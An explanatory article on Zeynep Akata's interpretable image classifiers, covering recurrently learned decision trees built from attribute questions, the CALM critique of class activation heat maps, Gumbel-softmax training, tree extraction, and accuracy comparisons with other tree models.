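# Zeynep Akata's interpretable models built from learned decision trees

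## Why build a readable classifier instead of explaining one afterwards?

Zeynep Akata is a computer scientist who works on explainable machine learning, the study of how people can find out why a trained model gave a particular answer. She is a professor at the Technical University of Munich and directs the Institute for Explainable Machine Learning at Helmholtz Munich, a research centre. Much of her work is on programs that recognise what is in a picture. With Stephan Alaniz, Diego Marcos and Bernt Schiele, she built one that reaches its answer through a series of yes/no questions, which a person can write out as a decision tree. They described it in *Learning Decision Trees Recurrently Through Communication* (Alaniz, Marcos et al., 2019), and the final version appeared in 2021 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference.

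The tree model is interpretable by design. Its computation includes steps a person can read, so it doesn't need a separate explanation afterwards. More commonly, people train a classifier for accuracy alone and then use a second procedure to find out what led to its answers.

### Classifiers, attributes and trees

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as 200 bird species. For about a decade, the standard kind was the convolutional neural network. It slides small filters over the picture in successive layers. The first filters respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as an eye or a stretch of plumage. The last of these layers divides the picture into a coarse grid and produces a list of numbers, called features, that summarise each cell. The network learns its filters from labelled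 examples. No programmer decides what a feature stands for, and most features have no name, so a person could read every number in the network and still not know why it classified a picture as a cardinal.

An attribute is a named property that classes share or lack, such as "has black wings". CUB, a collection of bird photographs used by many researchers in this field, comes with 312 attributes for its 200 species. Akata worked with attributes before she worked on explanation. The German national academy of sciences, Leopoldina, dates her method for recognising classes from a description alone to 2013 in *“ZukunftsWissen” Prize for computer scientist Zeynep Akata* (2025). With this method, a model trained only on cats and dogs can pick out a zebra if it is given a description of zebras.

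A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions, where each answer determines the next question or the final class. Anyone can follow the path from the first question to the last, and that path is the entire computation. Trees work well on tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or blood pressure. Pixels are a poor fit because a reader learns nothing about a bird from the brightness of one pixel. A readable tree for pictures therefore needs a component that first turns pixels into attributes.

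Post-hoc attribution leaves the trained network unchanged and scores each part of the input. Each score is meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. For images, researchers draw the scores as a heat map over the picture.

### How Akata divides explanations

In a profile by Authaler (2021), *Towards AI systems that can explain decisions*, Akata drew a different distinction, between introspection, or "looking inside the system", and justification. Her example of introspection was an attention map, which colours the regions of a picture by their influence, from red for the most influential through orange to yellow. Her example of justification was a system that identifies a bird as a cardinal, gives its red body, red beak and black face as the reasons, and draws boxes around those features in the photograph. Akata compared this to "questioning a witness in court" to find out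 whether the testimony is consistent.

Like a witness whose account is consistent but wrong, a justification can fit the evidence without describing what happened. A sentence about red beaks can match the photograph and still describe nothing the classifier computed. Alaniz and Akata (2019) made the same distinction in *Explainable Observer-Classifier for Explainable Binary Decisions*, an early version of the tree paper. In their terms, a "post-hoc rationalization" comes from a second neural network that justifies the first one's output, while introspection reveals the process inside the decision maker. They wanted a single model to provide both introspection and justification. The sequence of yes/no decisions would supply the introspection, and the attribute names attached to each decision would supply the justification.

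Akata classes heat maps as introspection, even when a researcher computes them after training. Her division therefore does not correspond to the one between models readable by design and models explained later, and her group has worked on both of these kinds.

The money for much of this came from a European Research Council Starting Grant called DEXIM, short for Deeply Explainable Intelligent Machines. The European Union's research database gives the aim as a "fully transparent" deep-learning approach to understanding visual scenes, trainable from end to end. The case for it, in CORDIS's *Making robots explain their actions*, is that opaque systems fail to win users' trust and that EU data-protection law requires automatic decision makers to be transparent. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, which covers the second half of 2023, lists three research questions:

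1. How can researchers build decision agents that explain their decisions in natural language, across a variety of vision tasks?
2. How can they do so with less external supervision?
3. How can several agents that work towards a common objective communicate in a way humans can interpret?

The tree paper is under the third question rather than the first because its system has two halves that exchange messages. One half sends questions without access to the image, and the other uses the image to answer them.

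In her later public remarks, Akata still talks about users but says less about design. In a March 2024 interview, Helmholtz Munich's *Extending the limits of our curiosity with the help of technological tools*, she spoke of making machine-learning technologies explainable so that users can access them more easily. In May 2026 the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML) released a short film in which she compares a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then put to many uses) to "a mirror to society", which gives a distorted image if the mirror itself is distorted. According to the accompanying text, MCML's *To Trust AI, We Need to Understand What Goes on* (2026), she holds that explainability should guide the development of models and not just be used to audit them. The method described is to identify which components of a model are responsible for flawed decisions and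 then adjust them. This gives explanation a role in building models, but it means repairing a large opaque model rather than starting with one whose steps a person can read.

### What goes wrong with a heat map

The case for building the explanation into the model is easiest to see with class activation mapping (CAM), which leaves the explanation outside. CAM is among the most widely used ways to draw heat maps. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2021), which Akata co-authored, critiques it in detail.

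CAM applies to networks that end in a particular way. For an image x, the last layer gives every class y its own grid of scores, with H rows and W columns. Write f(y,h,w) for the score of class y in the cell at row h and column w. The network averages each grid into one number per class and passes those numbers through the softmax function, which turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

a(y) = (1/HW) · Σ f(y,h,w), summed over all cells

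p(y|x) = exp(a(y)) / Σ exp(a(k)), summed over all classes k

To draw the heat map for a class, CAM goes back to that class's grid from before the averaging, sets negative scores to zero and divides by the largest score:

s(h,w) = max(0, f(y,h,w)) / (largest score in the grid of y)

If the grid had only three cells, and the scores for "cardinal" were 4, 1 and −1, the heat map values would be 1, 0.25 and 0. Adding 2 to every score of every class raises each class average by 2. This multiplies the top of the softmax fraction and every term at the bottom by exp(2), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. But CAM now starts from 6, 3 and 1, and the map becomes 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Subtracting 2 from the original scores instead gives 1, 0 and 0. If the second cell covers the wing, the wing appears to matter a little, a good deal or not at all, even though the classifier's answers are the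 same in all three cases. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor any of these constants.

A common repair subtracts the smallest score and then divides by the range. That removes the dependence on the constant (the toy map becomes 1, 0.4 and 0 in all three cases), but Kim and colleagues show that other problems remain. The cell with the lowest score always gets a zero, even though changing that score would change the average and therefore the prediction. The map's values also don't add up to the predicted probability or to anything else the network computes. The best definition of a CAM value they could give was one they considered "hardly communicable even to experts". They attribute all of these problems to the heat map being a separate calculation that plays no part in training the network or in its prediction.

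### Putting the map inside the model

Their alternative, class activation latent mapping (CALM), makes the location of the evidence a variable in the model. Call it z. It stands for the cell that holds the cue for recognising the image, and it is hidden (or "latent") because no training image comes with a label for it. The network splits into two branches at the end. One estimates where a cue is likely to be, p(z|x). The other estimates, for each cell, which class the image belongs to if the cue is there, p(y|x,z). Multiplying them gives the joint probability p(y,z|x), and the prediction is the sum over all cells:

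p(y|x) = Σ p(y,z|x) = Σ p(y|x,z) · p(z|x), summed over z

Suppose again that there are three cells. The first branch gives them weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gives "cardinal" probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The products, 0.54, 0.15 and 0.02, form the heat map without any rescaling, and their sum, 0.71, is the probability of "cardinal". Adding a constant to all the class scores in a cell has no effect, because the softmax now acts within each cell before any summing, so the constant cancels. Each value in the heat map is the probability that the cue was in that cell and the class was a cardinal.

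Because the values are probabilities, it also makes sense to add and subtract them. Subtracting one species' map from another's shows where the evidence for the two differs. The sum of the maps for all 200 bird species in CUB covers much more of the animal, which helps with the separate task of outlining it.

Training is harder without labels for z. Kim and colleagues tried two methods, and the choice between them made a large difference. The first maximises the probability of the correct class, summed over all cells (the marginal likelihood). In the second, expectation-maximisation, the model uses the correct class to estimate at each step which cells hold the cue, and that estimate becomes the target for the next update.

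To test the maps, they needed to know where the right evidence was. Nobody can observe this directly, so they estimated it from the bird annotations. For each pair of species, they listed the attributes that differ and matched each one to one of seven annotated body parts. For example, the fish crow and the Brandt cormorant differ at the head and the wing. The differing parts of the photograph counted as the correct answer. They kept the 191 pairs that differ in at most three parts and scored the difference between the two species' heat maps by mean pixel-wise average precision, which is high when the pixels with the largest values lie on the differing parts.

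| Model | Cue location, 191 bird pairs | Accuracy, CUB | Accuracy, OpenImages | Accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, heat map from CAM | 29.6 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| CALM, expectation-maximization | 34.3 | 71.8 | 70.1 | 70.4 |
| CALM, marginal likelihood | 27.3 | 59.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 |

Trained by expectation-maximization, CALM beat CAM by 4.7 points. Methods based on the network's gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, averaged between 13.9 and 21.4. The other version of CALM did worse than CAM, and that result deserves more attention than the 4.7-point gain. Both versions use the same equations, and in both the map is part of the prediction, so a map can be well defined and still be poor. Many different distributions of probability over the cells give the same p(y|x), and the network does not have to use z as the "location of the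 cue" just because z is defined that way.

A second reason for caution is that the test checks whether a map highlights the parts where two species differ, which is where a competent birdwatcher would look. A classifier that relied on the background would score badly even if its map showed this accurately. A separate experiment comes closer to testing whether a map shows what the classifier used. Kim and colleagues blurred the pixels each map ranked highest and measured how fast accuracy fell, compared with blurring pixels at random. On CUB and on OpenImages, a set of 100 everyday object classes, the two versions of CALM produced the steepest falls. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 general classes, the expectation-maximization version led by a smaller margin.

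CALM also makes only the end of the network interpretable. The layers that turn pixels into features remain as opaque as before, so Kim and colleagues call it a hybrid. CALM shows where the evidence was as part of its prediction, but the reader still has to guess what the network found there.

### Does readability have to cost accuracy?

The better maps came with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on OpenImages. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the new final step, a plain sum over cells, which leaves more of the work to the earlier layers. They also call the trade-off between interpretability and performance "unavoidable", citing a review of the field. Their CUB results do not fit that claim, since the version with the best maps was 1.2 points more accurate than the ordinary classifier. Alaniz and colleagues more cautiously write only that models offering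 introspection may lose performance.

The next sentence in the CALM paper cites the best-known opponent of this view, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the original model perfectly would make the original unnecessary. She also argues that heat maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on the same photograph of a dog. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates her proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless they can prove that no interpretable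 model is similarly accurate.

Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for structured data, meaning tables whose columns are already meaningful. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into a model without losing accuracy. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that readable models as good as the best black boxes may be out of reach for images and sounds, and that a system already in use can only be explained afterwards. The size of the trade-off for images should therefore be measured case by case.

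*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) offers a different reply to Rudin's argument about faithfulness. It accepts that such explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning, but denies that they need to. Human experts also give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. On this view, an explanation should be judged by whether it helps its user decide well or predict how the model will behave. This seems to be the strongest reply, because it concedes Rudin's premise and still gives heat maps a purpose. It also means that experiments can inform the dispute.

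The main experiment they rely on is in Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. In it, 113 American radiologists each judged whether a lung lesion was visible in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heat map. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on images with and without lesions, was 79.1% without the maps and 83.8% with them. In a parallel study at a Siemens factory, workers looking for defects in electronic products scored 88.6% without the maps and 96.3% with them.

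Hatherley and colleagues conclude from Senoner and colleagues' two experiments that heat maps help experts follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The factory results support both claims. Workers with heat maps overruled 96.9% of the wrong predictions, against 86.4% for those without. The radiologists' results support only the first claim. With heat maps, radiologists followed more of the correct predictions (82.1% against 72.4%) but overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% against 57.7%). Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms. This is a problem for a medical argument, because catching the AI's mistakes is a large part of why hospitals want explanations. Senoner and colleagues also compared heat maps only with no explanation, so they did not test Rudin's preferred alternative, a classifier that is readable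 by design.

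## How does the model learn a tree by asking questions?

The two-part design draws on research on programs that learn to communicate. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed how to train several networks as if they were one. During training the messages are ordinary numbers, so corrections for a receiver's mistake can pass back through the message to the sender, and no programmer has to decide what the messages mean. *Modeling Conceptual Understanding in Image Reference Games* (Corona, Alaniz and Akata, 2019), from the same year as the first version of the tree model, describes a related game in which the messages' meanings are fixed in advance. A speaker sees two pictures, picks one and names a single attribute of it, such as "brown back", and a listener guesses which picture the speaker meant. Some listeners handle certain attributes badly, as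 a colour-blind person would. The speaker keeps track of this with an LSTM, a network that updates a list of numbers after every new input. After 100 games with a colour-blind listener, the speaker almost always named shapes or patterns instead of colours. The tree model also has an LSTM and one-attribute messages, but the half with the LSTM can't see the picture and has to ask about it. Corrections also pass between the tree model's two halves, which Corona and colleagues did not allow in their game.

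Akata's group later applied limited messages to drawings. *Abstracting Sketches through Simple Primitives* (Alaniz, Mancini and colleagues, 2022) replaced each stroke of a sketch with one of seven simple shapes, so that one message carries a whole shape instead of three points on a line. When only 10% of a sketch's messages could be sent, a classifier recognised 67.1% of the redrawn sketches, compared with 51.2% when an earlier method redrew the strokes as lines and arcs, and 26.9% with the better of two methods that keep only the most useful pieces of the original strokes. With no limit on messages, the classifier recognised 97.2% of the original sketches and 91.8% of the redrawn ones, so the small vocabulary helped only when messages were scarce.

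### One round

Before the first question, a convolutional network extracts features from the picture. The attribute model then uses a small two-layer network to turn those features into a yes/no answer for every attribute in the vocabulary, which has 312 entries for CUB and 85 for AWA2, a set of 50 animal classes. Because these answers are fixed in advance, none can depend on earlier questions, and repeating a question would add no information.

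Write |A| for the number of attributes and t for the round. Alaniz and colleagues define a round as follows:

1. The tree model's LSTM holds a list of numbers, h(t−1), that encodes the current position in the tree. A small network turns this list into a score for each attribute, and the model picks one attribute by its index, c(t).
2. The attribute model returns its answer for that index, d(t), which is 1 for yes and 0 for no.
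3. The tree model records the answer in a memory, M. This is a table with |A| rows and 2 columns, which starts with a zero in every cell. The model writes a 1 in row c(t), in the column for the answer d(t).
4. The LSTM takes in the memory, the question and the answer, and produces h(t).
5. Another small network computes the class probabilities, ŷ(t), from the memory alone.

The memory needs two columns because one column could not distinguish "no" from "not asked yet". The LSTM always starts from the same state, so the first question is the same for every picture. In the tree that Alaniz and colleagues show for CUB, that question is whether the bird has white underparts. If the answer is yes, the next question is whether the breast has a solid pattern; if no, it is whether the belly is yellow.

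Step 5 is important for readability. The 2019 version by Alaniz and Akata had no such memory and predicted the class from the LSTM's list of numbers, none of which has a name. The 2021 version predicts the class using only a table that a person can read. After eight different questions about a bird, the table contains eight ones among its 624 cells. It doesn't record the order of the questions, so two paths that collect the same answers in a different order give the same class probabilities. The order affects only which question comes next.

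### How can a network learn from a choice?

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss (the measure of error) and then adjusts the weights to lower it. This method doesn't work when the model has to pick one item from a list. Suppose three attributes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the model asks about the first. If the second score rises to 1.1, the model still asks about the first and the loss stays the same. The gradient is zero, so it gives no information about whether the second question would have been better. Rounding an answer to 0 or 1 causes the same problem.

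The tree model relies on a solution called Gumbel-softmax, from Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*. It starts from an exact way of drawing a random option. If option i has probability π_i, add a random number g_i to log π_i and take the option with the largest total. When g_i = −log(−log u), with u drawn evenly between 0 and 1, this picks each option with exactly its own probability. Gumbel-softmax then replaces "take the largest" with a smooth version that has a temperature, τ:

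y_i = exp((log π_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ), summed over all options j

If the totals for three attributes are 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.5 gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at 0.1 the first weight is 1.00 to two decimals. A small change in a score changes these weights slightly, so they have a useful gradient.

A low temperature keeps the weights close to a real choice, but the gradient then varies wildly from one random draw to the next. Raising the temperature steadies the gradient, but it is then the gradient of a blend unlike any real choice. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), a paper on such estimators, still describes this trade-off. Alaniz and colleagues set only a starting temperature and let training adjust it along with the model's weights.

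A blend would also be unreadable, because weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 amount to asking about three attributes at once, and the reply could be a fraction. The straight-through version of the method avoids this by rounding the blend to a single choice, here 1, 0 and 0, when the model computes its prediction. When the model computes the gradient, it ignores the rounding and uses the gradient of the blend. The messages are then discrete even during training, but the gradient is only approximate because the prediction used the rounded choice.

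The attribute model uses a softmax with a temperature over two options, yes and no, without adding noise. Random noise helps with choosing questions because it makes the tree model try attributes it would otherwise pass over. The answers don't need noise because the same photograph should get the same answer each time. The 2019 version added noise to both the choice of questions and the answers.

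### What the training rewards

Each round contributes two errors to the loss, one for the class and one for the attribute. Both are cross-entropies (CE): the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. Over T rounds the full loss is:

L = (1/T) · Σ [(1 − λ) · CE(y, ŷ(t)) + λ · CE(α(y,c(t)), â(c(t)))], summed over rounds t = 1 to T

Here y is the true class, α(y,c) is the human label for attribute c in that class, and â(c) is the attribute model's prediction for it. The weight λ sets how much the human labels count in training. When λ = 0, the model is RDTC, whose two halves learn their questions from the classification error alone. When λ is above 0, it is aRDTC, whose answers are also trained to match the human labels. The main tests of aRDTC used λ = 0.2.

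Take two rounds with λ = 0.2. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 after the first question and 0.9 after the second, and gives the correct attribute labels probabilities of 0.8 and 0.9. (The attribute error has to use the probability behind the answer, because the logarithm of a flat 0 would be infinite.)

- Round 1: 0.8 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.223 = 0.599
- Round 2: 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 0.105 = 0.105
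- Average: (0.599 + 0.105) / 2 = 0.352

Almost four fifths of this loss comes from the uncertainty about the class after the first question, so the easiest way to reduce it is to ask a better first question. Alaniz and colleagues also tried applying the loss only in the last round. The final accuracy on CUB and AWA2 was the same, but the tree had more nodes and its predictions in earlier rounds were worse.

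The attribute error applies only to attributes the model asks about, so the tree model can learn not to ask about those that are hard to predict or of little use. Training also never ties an attribute to its name if the model never asks about it.

The labels apply to classes rather than individual images. An attribute counts as present in a species if more than half of the annotations for it agree, and every photograph of that species gets the same label, even if the relevant part of the bird isn't visible.

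### The link to information gain

Many classical tree-building methods choose questions by information gain, which is how much a question reduces uncertainty about the class. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. Four equally common classes have an entropy of 2 bits. A question that separates two of them from the other two leaves 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. A question that separates one class from the other three leaves 0 bits a quarter of the time and 1.58 bits otherwise, which averages 1.19 bits, so it gains only 0.81 bits.

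In each round, the question that lowers the class error most is the one that removes the most entropy. The class predictor receives only the answers so far, so it must give the same probabilities to every image with the same answers. Its best prediction is the actual proportions of the classes in that group, and its average cross-entropy then equals the group's entropy.

Alaniz and colleagues call the two "equivalent", which is a little too strong. The nearest proof concerns a later model with a very similar asker and classifier. In *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed that the asker with the lowest expected error always picks the question with the highest information gain. They measure error by the KL divergence, but *IP-CRR* (2025), which applies the method to chest radiology reports, notes that for class labels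 minimising this is equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. The proof assumes that the asker and classifier can be any functions, and it covers only sequences of answers that can occur in training. It also treats the questions and their answers as fixed and considers only one next question at a time.

The tree model does not meet the last two conditions. Its attribute model learns the answers during training, so it can reshape a split as well as choose one. The loss also averages over all rounds, and an early question stays in the memory, so the error in round 5 affects the question learned for round 1. Suppose two equally common species differ only in that one has wings and belly of the same colour and the other does not. A question about the wings or the belly alone gains nothing, but the two together identify the species. A third question, about size, gains 0.2 bits. A method that always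 takes the largest immediate gain picks size first and has 0.8 bits of uncertainty left after each of the first two rounds, 1.6 in total. Picking wings and then belly leaves 1 bit and then 0, a total of 1. The averaged loss favours the second order, so the tree model can in principle look ahead where a classical tree would not.

The number of classes sets a minimum depth for a tree of yes/no questions, however good the questions are. Seven answers can distinguish at most 2⁷ = 128 groups, so a tree that names all 200 bird species in CUB needs at least one path of 8 questions (2⁸ = 256). For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet the minimum is 10, because 2⁹ is 512. Real paths are usually longer, since few attributes split the remaining classes evenly. In one example, the model of Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed 14 questions to assign a probability above 99% to a bird being a Laysan albatross.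 Alaniz and colleagues tried maximum path lengths between 5 and 25 questions. With 5 questions a tree can name at most 32 species, which caps the average accuracy on CUB at 16%. Accuracy rose with the maximum length and then levelled off.

### Writing out the tree

After training, the tree exists only implicitly in the weights of the LSTM and the small networks around it. To write it out, Alaniz and colleagues first remove the noise, so that the tree model always selects its highest-scoring question. They then start with an empty tree and run the training images through the system one by one.

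Each image begins at the root. At every step, the tree model supplies its current class probabilities and its next question. If the tree has no node at that point, the procedure adds one and stores both in it. If any class has a probability above 0.95, the path ends. Otherwise, the image goes left if the answer is yes and right if it is no, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the maximum number of questions. Because paths end once a class passes the 0.95 threshold, allowing more rounds in training does not make the final tree larger.

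Every node stores a class prediction, not just the last one on each path, so a user can cut the tree at any depth without retraining. A shallower cut gives a shorter explanation but a less certain answer.

### Is the tree the same as the network?

Alaniz and colleagues write that their model can be "converted exactly into a standard decision tree". This is true of the half that asks the questions. Once the noise is removed, the LSTM's state and the memory depend only on the questions and answers so far. All images that reach a node share the same history, so the probabilities and next question stored there are exactly what the network would compute. The match holds only if the network also stops at 0.95, because further questions could change its prediction.

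The equality holds only "given the attribute prediction" of the other half, as they say. That half is a ResNet-152, a convolutional network with 152 layers, plus the small network on top. Unlike CALM, the tree names the evidence. It can show that the system took a bird to have black wings and that this determined its choice of species, but not which pixels led to that answer. In a tree for medical records, anyone can check the answer to a question such as "is the patient over 60?" against the record. Here the answer comes from a network as opaque as the one a heat map is meant to explain.

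The extracted tree contains only the branches that training images followed. A tree with 25 levels of questions has about 33.6 million possible paths, while CUB has about 11,000 images in total, each of which follows one path. A new photograph can easily produce a combination of answers that no training image produced. It then reaches a point where the extracted tree has no node, and the published procedure has no rule for what to do next.

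A missing node doesn't stop the network, because it can compute a prediction and a next question for any history. In the code that Alaniz and colleagues released, the evaluation commands run test images through the trained model, with or without the stop at 0.95, so a missing node would not interrupt the test. Someone working from a printed copy of the tree could use the prediction stored at the last node, but this may differ from the network's prediction. They could also use the network to compute the missing node, which would make the tree match the network exactly again. Alaniz and Akata pointed out in 2019 that one can map all possible paths up to a chosen length in advance. This is practical for 8 questions, which require at most 255 question nodes, but not for 25.

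Filling in the missing node makes the tree faithful to the network, but it doesn't make the prediction reliable. The node was missing because the finished attribute model doesn't give that combination of answers for any training image, yet the class predictor bases its prediction on it. A reader would see an ordinary path of named questions and couldn't tell that no training images reached its last steps. The extraction procedure could count the training images that reach each node as it runs, and storing those counts in the tree would reveal the problem.

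## Does deciding by yes/no questions cost accuracy?

RDTC, the version trained without attribute names, scores almost as well as an ordinary classifier. Alaniz and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-152 on each image collection and compared it with their two models and several other trees. They ran every model five times and reported mean per-class accuracy, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

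| Model | What it decides from | AWA2 | CUB | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | All image features at once | 98.2 | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| RDTC | Learned yes/no questions without names | 98.0 | 78.1 | 72.8 |
| aRDTC | Yes/no questions about named attributes | 98.1 | 77.9 | – |
| dNDF | Soft tree on image features | 97.6 | 73.8 | 72.6 |
| Classical tree | One image feature at a time | 92.3 | 43.5 | 55.2 |
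| Classical tree | One predicted attribute at a time | 97.9 | 70.6 | – |

RDTC loses 0.2 points of accuracy on AWA2 and ImageNet and 0.9 on CUB. CALM lost 4.1 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten everyday classes, Alaniz and colleagues found that RDTC scored 93.1%, against 93.3%. Tying the answers to names made little difference. aRDTC scored 0.1 points more than RDTC on AWA2 and 0.2 less on CUB, where its own runs had a spread of 0.6.

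The deep neural decision forest (dNDF) is an earlier combination of trees and neural networks. Alaniz and colleagues used a single tree from it because a forest of many trees is harder to read. This tree sends each image down both branches at every node, with a weight for each branch, and averages the predictions of all the leaves. RDTC follows only one path but was still more accurate on all three collections, by 4.3 points on CUB.

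### Where does the accuracy come from?

The two classical trees help separate the causes of the accuracy loss. CART, a standard tree-building algorithm, chose their questions after the network had finished training. On CUB, a tree that splits on one image feature at a time reaches 43.5% accuracy, 35.5 points below the ResNet. If a small network first turns the features into attributes, the tree reaches 70.6%, so predicting attributes recovers most of the loss without training the questions and answers together. Joint training in aRDTC adds another 7.3 points.

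On AWA2 the same comparison gives 97.9% and 98.1%, a difference smaller than the 0.9 spread across the classical tree's runs. The evidence for joint training therefore comes mainly from CUB, where the classes are closely related birds and there was more accuracy left to gain.

Another baseline uses all 312 attributes at once instead of asking about them one at a time. It predicts every attribute and feeds the predictions into a single linear layer, which predicts the class. It scored 77.3% on CUB, slightly below aRDTC's 77.9%, although the spread between runs was about as large as that difference. Asking a short series of questions was therefore no less accurate than using all the attributes together.

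The model stores its progress in two places, the LSTM's unnamed list of numbers and the readable table of answers. Alaniz and colleagues also tested versions trained with only one of the two. The numbers in brackets are the median number of distinct attributes each version used.

| What the model keeps | CUB, named attributes | CUB, no names | ImageNet, no names |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM only | 69.1 (32) | 73.0 (50) | 60.8 (159) |
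| Table of answers only | 76.4 (52) | 77.2 (93) | 71.6 (82) |
| Both | 77.9 (38) | 78.1 (42) | 72.8 (46) |

The table, which a person can read, matters more for accuracy than the LSTM. On ImageNet, adding the table to the LSTM raises the score by 12 points, while adding the LSTM to the table raises it by only 1.2. A likely reason is that an LSTM rewrites its list after every answer and can lose earlier ones, while the table keeps each answer unchanged. Adding the LSTM to the table does reduce the number of attributes used on ImageNet from 82 to 46. With named attributes, the full model uses 38 of the 312 in CUB, so a reader has to learn only about an eighth of them.

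The 2019 version had only the LSTM. On ImageNet, without named attributes, Alaniz and Akata reported 60.77% accuracy, almost the same as the LSTM-only model of 2021. On CUB with named attributes, they reported 44.68%, with a spread of about 6 points between runs. The table of answers can't account for the whole rise from 44.68% to 77.9%, because the LSTM-only model of 2021 already reached 69.1%.

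The baselines on CUB also improved between 2019 and 2021. A classical tree on predicted attributes rose from 4.87% to 70.6%, and one on image features rose from 19.33% to 43.5%. Neither tree has an LSTM or a table of answers, so better image features or attribute predictions probably account for much of the improvement on CUB. On ImageNet, the classical tree scored 55.2% both times, so the gain there does seem to come from the table.

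### How much do the names cost?

Alaniz and colleagues varied λ, the weight on the human attribute labels, from 0.01 to 0.99. Class accuracy fell slightly as λ approached 1, and raising λ above 0.2 made the answers match the labels only slightly better. They describe this as a trade-off between explainability and accuracy, but the trade-off is small.

One reason may be that an answer that matches its class-level label also helps identify the right class, so the two parts of the loss seldom conflict. Labels for individual photographs could reduce accuracy more, because a photograph of a black-winged species would be labelled "no black wings" if the wings were hidden.

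### Is the tree small?

A dNDF of depth D has 2^D − 1 decision nodes, each with its own weights, and needs retraining for every new depth. RDTC trains once and has the same number of weights at any depth. Alaniz and colleagues report that RDTC matched or beat the dNDF with up to ten times fewer distinct nodes.

The count of 38 appears to treat an attribute as one node even when the tree tests it in several places. It is a good measure of how many questions the model has to learn, but it understates how much a person has to read. A tree of yes/no questions that separates 200 species has at least 199 decision points, even if it uses only 38 attributes.

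### Two other trees from the same period

In *NBDT*, Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2021) put groups of classes at the tree's nodes instead of attributes. The last layer of an ordinary classifier has one list of weights for each class. Their method clusters these lists to group similar classes, and gives each node the average of the lists below it. At each node, an image matches one child's average better than the other's. The method then names the nodes using WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns, so the node above "dog" and "cat" becomes "mammal". The tree shows that the network classified an image as a mammal, but not which visible property led to that decision.

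On ImageNet, Wan and colleagues' tree scored 76.60%, and the network behind it, an EfficientNet, scored 77.23%. Because RDTC uses a different network, it is fairer to compare how much accuracy each tree loses relative to its own network. Wan's tree loses 0.6 points and RDTC loses 0.2. Wan and colleagues compared their tree with Akata's 2019 version, and put that version's loss at 17.5 points by measuring from a ResNet-152 that scores 78.31%. Alaniz and Akata reported 73.01% for their own ResNet-152, which makes the loss 12.2 points.

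The main results of Wan and colleagues use soft decisions, which can undo an early mistake. For example, the first node might give the wrong branch a probability of 0.55 and the correct branch 0.45. If the wrong branch then splits evenly between two classes, each gets 0.275. If the correct branch gives the correct class 0.9, that class gets 0.405 and wins. A hard tree would follow only the wrong branch, so it could not reach the correct class.

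The preprint *NBDT* (2020) compares soft and hard decisions. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, one network scored 67.65% by itself, 67.72% with a soft tree and 64.39% with a hard one. On CIFAR-10 the soft and hard trees tied. Soft decisions make the explanation less complete, because the prediction draws on every branch while the user sees one path. RDTC's decisions are all hard, so its small loss of accuracy on ImageNet already includes their effect.

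Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020) introduced ProtoTree in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*. Each node checks whether any part of a photograph resembles a patch learned from the training photographs, so the tree needs no attribute labels. It makes soft decisions during training, but switching to hard ones afterwards lowered its accuracy on CUB only slightly, from 82.20% to 82.07%. A hard path had 8.3 decisions on average.

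ProtoTree's 82.2% is higher than RDTC's 78.1%, but earlier training on wildlife photographs could account for the difference. Nauta and colleagues started from a network trained on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, while Alaniz and colleagues started from one trained on ImageNet. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2%, about as accurate as the less readable networks that Nauta and colleagues cite, but a user then has up to 45 patches to check.

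A patch has no name, so the reader has to work out what the node responded to. One ProtoTree used a green leaf to distinguish the gray catbird from the black tern, because the terns in the training pictures were usually surrounded by sky or water. Discovering this is useful for someone debugging the model. aRDTC has no question about leaves, although its attribute model could still use a leaf to answer a question about wings.

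### How do wrong answers add up?

A hard tree can't revisit an earlier answer, so if each class has a single leaf, one wrong answer leads to the wrong class. If each answer is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of getting eight in a row right is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. To match RDTC's 78.1% accuracy on CUB with eight independent answers, each would need to be right about 97% of the time.

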